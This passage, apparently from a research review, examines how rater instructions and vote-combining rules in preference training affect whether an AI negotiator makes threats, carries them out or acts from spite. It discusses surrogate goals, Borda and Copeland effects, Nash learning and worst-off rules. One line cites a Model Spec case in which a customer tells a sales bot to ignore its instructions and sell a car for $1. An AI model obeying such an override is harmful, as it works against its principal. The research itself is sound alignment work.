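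They also suggested filtering out human feedback that could select for spite. A filter might discard votes for replies that harm the buyer without helping the seller, such as publishing the buyer's phone number after the sale has fallen through. Filtering is harder when it depends on the rater's motive. Two raters might both vote to refuse further dealings with a buyer who lied, one to discourage lying and the other to make the buyer suffer. Removing both votes could leave the model unable to deter anyone, but the spiteful feedback would remain if both were kept.

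Macé and colleagues therefore want better tests for spite, including ways to examine an AI system's reasons for punishing someone. A developer could also ask raters to give a reason with each vote, but some would give a respectable reason for a vengeful choice. Macé and colleagues cite evidence that people who explain their revenge as deterrence are often rationalising.

### Specifying the response to a threat in advance

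For some threats, the developer can specify the desired response without asking raters. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested this with surrogate goals, which are extra goals that make an agent treat a harmless threat as seriously as a harmful one.

In their example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the adverts. She can now threaten to burn the money instead, which would cost her the same and be as likely to succeed. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

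The agent must therefore respond to the substitute threat as it would have responded to the real one. Oesterheld and colleagues tried four ways to achieve this:

- a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one
- fine-tuning on the model's own responses to the matching real threats
- three separate prompts, which had the model detect a substitute threat, translate it into the real one, and respond to the translation
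- the same three prompts, with a model fine-tuned to do the translation

The prompts are separate because the model may be more likely to refuse if it is told that a threat is harmless. The third prompt shows it only the translated threat, so it has no reason to take the threat less seriously.

The researchers built 101 scenarios, each with a real threat and a substitute that would cost the threatener the same amount. Fine-tuning and a three-prompt method were about equally good at making models respond to both the same way, and both did much better than the simple prompt. The three-prompt method had the fewest side effects, while fine-tuning and the simple prompt changed some models' behaviour elsewhere in unwanted ways. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, an old model. The agents could only give in or refuse, whereas a real negotiator could also make a counteroffer.

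Surrogate goals don't make an agent tougher or more conciliatory, so an agent that gives in to 30% of real threats should also give in to 30% of substitute threats. Ordinary raters might well undo this. Someone who reads "Leave the market or I'll burn $100 of my own money" will probably choose the reply that refuses, because giving in looks absurd. Training on that choice would teach the model to ignore substitute threats, and Alice would go back to threatening the adverts. Raters would need an instruction to judge whether the model responds to the substitute threat as it would to the real one, even if that response looks foolish on its own.

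### An experiment with matched transcripts

Testing instructions on human raters requires transcripts in which threats, follow-through and price vary independently. In ordinary negotiations they don't, because following through on a threat often means losing the sale. In the phone sale, they can vary independently if the buyer comes back the next morning regardless of what happened to the listing.

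| What the model writes | What it does at six o'clock | Keeps its word? |
|---|---|---|
| "Pay $200 by six or I'll take the listing down." | Takes it down | Yes |
| "Pay $200 by six or I'll take the listing down." | Leaves it up | No |
| "I'll leave the listing up tonight." | Leaves it up | Yes |
| "I'll leave the listing up tonight." | Takes it down | No |

Each version would have four endings: a sale at $150, $170 or $190, or no sale. That makes 16 transcripts, with the same length and politeness throughout. If raters score each one, two subtractions separate their tastes at any given ending:

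- effect of threatening = average score of the two versions with a threat − average score of the two without
- effect of keeping one's word = average score of the two versions that keep it − average score of the two that break it

The endings without a sale matter because negotiators never have to carry out a threat that always works. Macé and colleagues describe how the prospect of harsh punishment can keep every agent cooperative during training, so no agent ever carries out the punishment and training has no chance to correct it.

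The experiment would then test the transcripts under every combination of instructions. Each rater would have a 50% chance of getting each of three additions to the instructions: the seller's standpoint, the payoffs, and the separate scores. This would create eight groups, from raters with no additions to raters with all three. Every rater would also choose between pairs of transcripts, so that the groups' votes are comparable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of votes for one side of a pair, the researchers would need about 390 raters with an addition and 390 without it. Because each addition goes to half of the raters, the same 780 people could test all three. Detecting whether one addition changes the effect of another would take more raters.

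Two comparisons would be especially informative. In the first, raters choose between a model that carries out its threat and loses the sale and one that drops the threat and sells for $170. In the second, the model makes no threat, and raters choose between a sale at $170 and a sale at $190. A useful instruction would reduce votes for the lost sale without reducing votes for the $190 sale. An instruction that reduced both would be making raters care less about the seller's money. The researchers should repeat the test with other goods and services, since people may have particular ideas about how to sell a phone.

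The instructions should not tell raters to prefer compromise, because many would comply and their votes would then measure obedience. A developer who has already decided that the model should compromise could write that into an AI judge's prompt, as Kwon and colleagues did with their styles, and avoid paying raters.

### Would a softer model be exploited?

One objection is that other negotiators will take advantage of a model that has learned to be conciliatory. Kwon and colleagues' push-over reached a deal every time but finished almost three points behind its partner. Counterparts are also getting better at finding weakness. In completed deals, Liu and colleagues' trained buyer won almost twice as much of the available gap as GPT-5.4 did. A seller that has learned to always avoid conflict would do badly against such a buyer.

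A model can be made less stubborn without becoming a pushover. Kwon and colleagues' versatile negotiator reached agreement 98% of the time and did about as well as its partner. Written rules can also protect the principal. In one *Model Spec* example, a customer tells a car dealer's bot to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1, and the correct response is a brief refusal.

Macé and colleagues give two reasons why rivals might not exploit a less spiteful AI much. Rivals may not know what shaped its preferences, or they may have committed to a strategy before learning anything about it. They add that reducing spite matters most if the AI has ended up with goals its developers didn't intend, and that the worry that an AI sharing human values would get worse deals doesn't apply in that case.

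Hiding the limits of a shop's chatbot from customers is poor protection, however, because customers can compare notes and a trained buyer can learn those limits by trial and error. Surrogate goals, meanwhile, require the other side to be well informed, because Alice will switch to the harmless threat only if she believes that Bob's agent takes it seriously. A developer that relied on both defences would have to convince rivals that the surrogate goal was real while hiding how readily the model gives in.

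Researchers could measure the size of the risk by training one copy of a seller model on each group's votes from the experiment and having every copy sell the same items to Liu and colleagues' buyer. If the copies trained on votes from raters with fuller instructions made fewer pointless threats but got lower prices, the difference in price would be the amount the seller loses from the change.

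## Changing how raters' votes are combined

A developer can also keep the same raters and instructions but combine the votes differently. Suppose the phone's seller asks for a reply to the $120 offer, and the model drafts three:

- threat: "Pay $200 by six or I'll take the listing down."
- polite firmness: "Thanks for the offer, but the price is $200."
- concession: "I could do $170."

Of 100 raters, 55 rank threat first, polite firmness second and concession last. The other 45 rank polite firmness first, concession second and threat last. Each row of the table gives the share of raters who prefer that row's reply to each of the others.

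| Reply | Against threat | Against polite firmness | Against concession | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Polite firmness | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| Concession | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.45 |

Threat beats each of the other two replies head-to-head, by 55 votes to 45. But polite firmness gets the most votes across all the pairings, because every rater prefers it to concession. Either reply could reasonably count as the group's choice, depending on the rule for combining votes.

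### The voting rule inside a reward model

Ordinary preference-based fine-tuning already has a rule for combining raters' votes, although few developers chose it deliberately. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model trained on everyone's pooled votes ranks replies by their Borda count, which is how often raters prefer each reply across all pairwise comparisons. The proof assumes unlimited votes, pairs drawn evenly at random, and a reward model that can give any reply any score.

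The result follows from how training fits the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts votes from the differences between replies' scores. If a reply wins more often than the model predicts, raising its score improves the fit. At the best fit, each reply's predicted win total therefore equals its actual total. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the scores must rank the replies in the same order as their win totals.

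In the example, the best-fitting scores are 0.53 for polite firmness, 0 for threat and −0.99 for concession. These scores predict that 63% of raters prefer polite firmness to threat, but only 45% do. The prediction is off because a single scale has to fit all three pairs. If the language model starts out giving each reply equally often, training it on these scores with a penalty weight of 0.1 makes it give the polite but firm reply more than 99% of the time.

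The Borda count tends to favour replies that most people can accept over replies that divide them. Halpern and colleagues note the usual criticism that it can favour bland options over distinctive ones, though that may be an advantage for a negotiator.

Real reward models don't fully meet the conditions of the proof. They score replies by shared features, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank one reply below another even when every rater prefers the first. In the phone sale, that would mean scoring concession above polite firmness. This second proof doesn't show that such rankings are common.

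### Which pairs the raters see

If raters only compare threat with polite firmness, threat wins 55% of the votes, and strong optimisation can then make the model threaten in about 88% of its replies. The raters hold the same opinions as before, but their recorded votes don't include their unanimous preference for polite firmness over concession.

Which pairs raters compare can affect the scores as much as who the raters are. Threat can get the top score even when some comparisons include concession. If the other two pairs are equally common, this happens once more than about 69% of comparisons are between threat and polite firmness. A developer could reach that figure by accident, since a model that rarely concedes will rarely write a concession for raters to judge.

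Paraphrases can also change the winner. Suppose the model writes nine versions of the threat, which raters find equally good, along with one politely firm reply and one concession. Each threat then has a total of 5.10, and the firm reply has 5.05. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to replies with many near-copies. The correction needs a measure of similarity, so someone has to decide whether "Other people are interested, so decide today" is a version of the threat or a different reply.

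Raters who understand the rule could exploit it too. If 36 of the 55 who like the threat pretended to prefer concession to polite firmness, the total for polite firmness would fall to 1.09 and the threat would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way. Paid raters have little reason to do so, but users whose votes train their own assistant might have one.

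*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove raters' incentive to lie. Its main example is random dictatorship, which follows the first choice of a randomly chosen rater. However, the model would threaten 55% of the time under that rule.

### Rules that choose the threat

Before training, many developers replace a split vote with the majority's choice, treating the minority's votes as noise. According to Halpern and colleagues, this step changes the rule from the Borda count to the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. The threat wins two contests, polite firmness one and concession none, so this step would make the threat the top-scoring reply.

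Nash learning from human feedback also chooses the threat. It looks for a mix of replies that no other mix would beat in a majority of comparisons, without scoring the replies. If one reply wins every head-to-head vote, and no penalty keeps the model near its starting point, the model always gives that reply. If the votes form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, it mixes several replies. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) cites earlier experiments on summarising text in which a version of Nash learning outperformed RLHF. But summarising doesn't involve making threats, so those results don't show that Nash learning is a good rule for a negotiator.

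*Differential Voting* (2026) shows that developers can reproduce several classical voting rules by changing the loss, the formula that training minimises. They can therefore choose a rule rather than accept the one built into their usual method.

### Separate groups and the worst-off group

A developer can train a separate reward model for each group of raters instead of pooling all the votes. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) identify the groups from the votes. Their algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on its raters' votes, and repeats. It then trains the language model to improve the result for whichever group is currently worst off.

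They first showed how a pooled reward model treats a minority. GPT-4 played raters from two groups with different tastes, and the researchers varied the groups' relative sizes. The table shows how often the pooled model predicted each group's choices correctly.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
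| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When the majority's raters outnumbered the minority's 10 to 1, predictions of the minority's choices based on the pooled votes were less accurate than a coin toss. A language model trained on these votes beat the original model in 55% of comparisons judged by the majority's tastes and 45% judged by the minority's. Training with the worst-off rule raised those figures to 57.5% and 60%. However, that training used an even split of raters, and pooled training on an even split got 56% and 52%. The test used only 50 questions.

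To apply the rule to the phone sale, we need to know how much each group values each reply. Suppose these values, or utilities, are as follows.

| Raters | Threat | Polite firmness | Concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 who rank threat first | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 45 who rank polite firmness first | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.27 |

If the model must always give the same reply, the worst-off rule chooses polite firmness, which gives every rater at least 0.8. But a language model can vary its replies, and if it threatens one time in six and is politely firm otherwise, both groups get 0.83. The rule therefore adds some threats, because the raters who like threats are the worse-off group when the model never makes any. If those raters valued polite firmness at only 0.1, the rule would have the model threaten 47% of the time.

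The rule also doesn't account for group size. Five raters who wanted the model to publish the buyer's phone number would get as much protection as the other 95. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Reward models don't provide a common scale for comparing groups. Adding 1 to every score in one group's model leaves its predictions unchanged, but can change which group looks worst off. The developer has to set the scales another way.

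### How much average welfare a rule can lose

Another aim is to give raters the highest average utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far a rule can fall short of this. A rule's distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the rule achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means the rule could lose half of the achievable average utility.

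They assume that utilities run from 0 to 1 and that people sometimes vote against their own preference, more often when they care less. A number called β sets how reliable the votes are. At β = 4.6, a rater choosing between their most and least valued replies makes the wrong choice 1% of the time. With unlimited votes, the distortion of Nash learning is at most

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

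which is about 2.34 at that value of β. No rule can guarantee better if each rater judges only one pair. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, RLHF has a worse guarantee, which lies somewhere between 2.34 and its square, about 5.5. With a penalty, its worst case can grow exponentially with β, and if some pairings are much more common than others, it has no limit at all.

These are worst cases, and the exponential one depends on most of the comparisons shown to raters including a reply that the starting model almost never gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how RLHF performs when the compared replies come from the starting model. Halpern and colleagues cite a 2026 paper written in reply, subtitled *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*.

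So far, every rater in the phone example has voted exactly by their ranking. In the next table, raters can make mistakes, with β = 4.6. The utilities are the same as above, except that in the second row, the raters who favour threat value polite firmness at only 0.1.

| Value of polite firmness to threat's supporters | Votes for threat over polite firmness | Average utility, threat | Average utility, polite firmness | Pooled training chooses | Nash learning chooses |
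|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40% | 0.55 | 0.89 | Polite firmness | Polite firmness |
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.55 | 0.51 | Polite firmness | Threat |

When the raters who prefer the threat care little about the difference, so many of them vote for the other reply by mistake that the threat loses its majority. They make this mistake more often the weaker their preference is. Nash learning finds the reply with the higher average welfare in both rows, while pooled training misses it in the second and loses about 8% of the achievable welfare.

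This works only if people with weak preferences vote less consistently. If all 55 always choose the threat, however little they care, both rows show the same 55% majority, and Nash learning produces the threat in both. In the first row, the average utility would then be 0.55 when 0.89 was possible. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when raters always vote by their preferences, no method is guaranteed to rank replies by average utility, even with unlimited comparisons.

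Developers could collect more than one choice per rater. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each rater can, under some assumptions, reveal the mix of opinions in a population. How long a rater takes to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel. In the phone sale, a second comparison would help distinguish 100 people who barely care from two opposed camps.

### Experiments that changed the rule

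In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to gender-related prompts. About three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed in about 85% of cases. The researchers then fine-tuned seven models on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement between raters in five ways, and measured how the models behaved.

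| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using only the majority's rating. The minority's ratings probably carried useful information, because averaging all the ratings did almost as well as keeping them separate. Averaging leaves only one rating per answer, just as using the majority's does, so it had no extra training data. Some of the advantage of keeping every rating could still come from having more data.

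The rule for combining votes affected toxicity more than the raters' gender did. Keeping every rating instead of only the majority's lowered the toxicity score by a further 0.084, while training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered it by 0.035. A five-point scale also worked better than a yes-or-no one (−0.242 against −0.198), perhaps because it records some strength of feeling. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers, and its scores agreed with human experts' 85% of the time.

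Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a rule that avoids replies people disagree about. Their reward model estimates a range of scores for each reply and uses the low end. They trained it on votes from raters who had judged either helpfulness or harmlessness, with no label showing which. An ordinary reward model trained on the same votes scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. The best cautious version did so for 13%, and was slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness (66% against 68%). In the phone example, the threat would have a wide range because 55 raters put it first and 45 put it last, so a cautious rule would probably score polite firmness higher.

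A developer can also give different users different replies. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, designed a method that learns one policy for many overlapping groups and extends Gölz and colleagues' guarantee to each of them. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08 under their method, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning.

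None of these experiments had a model bargain. To test bargaining, a developer could collect one set of raters' votes on threats, firm replies and concessions. It could then train a separate copy of a model on those votes under each rule for combining them, and count how often each copy threatened, conceded and closed a sale. Collecting the votes is the expensive part, and it would only have to be done once.

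### Measuring who is a hawk

A developer can balance hawks and doves only if it knows which raters are which. Hawks tend to reward belligerence and doves tend to punish it, so the 55 raters who like the threat may be mostly hawks. If the developer knew that the model's users were evenly divided, it could give the two groups equal weight, and the vote between the threat and polite firmness would tie.

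Political affiliation is a poor substitute for a direct measure. In Ali and colleagues' data, liberals often disagreed with each other about toxicity, as did conservatives. A questionnaire about military force might not predict how people feel about a deadline in a negotiation over a phone. Chakraborty and colleagues avoid a questionnaire by grouping raters according to their votes, but those groups might differ in their taste for short replies rather than for threats.

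Some raters may not have a settled opinion to measure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that developers should ask whether a vote reflects a stable preference before deciding how to combine it with others. A rater who has never sold anything online might choose the threat today and polite firmness tomorrow. Changing the weight of such votes wouldn't make them more meaningful.

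### The buyer's missing vote

All of these rules count only the raters' preferences. Brodkey and colleagues' approach would ideally give each seller the reply that seller likes best, which raises average utility in the example to 1. However, 55% of buyers would then receive a threat.

A developer could add the buyer as a third group. Suppose the buyer values concession at 1, polite firmness at 0.5 and threat at 0. With the first set of utilities, the model would stop threatening under the worst-off rule and would concede 23% of the time, even though all 100 raters prefer polite firmness to concession. The seller would lose money because the buyer's preferences were counted, and few sellers would accept that from their own negotiator. Fixed limits on lying and harmful threats would protect the buyer without giving them a say in the price.

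### A bias that every rater shares

All 100 raters prefer polite firmness to concession. Suppose they are wrong, because the buyer would pay $170 but will leave if the seller repeats $200. The Borda count, the Copeland rule, Nash learning and the worst-off rule would all still rank polite firmness above concession. A separate reward model for each group wouldn't help either, because both groups make the same mistake.

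The same is true of the raters who saw only the turn after a missed deadline. If all of them prefer taking the listing down to offering $170, each of these rules trains the model to carry out the threat.
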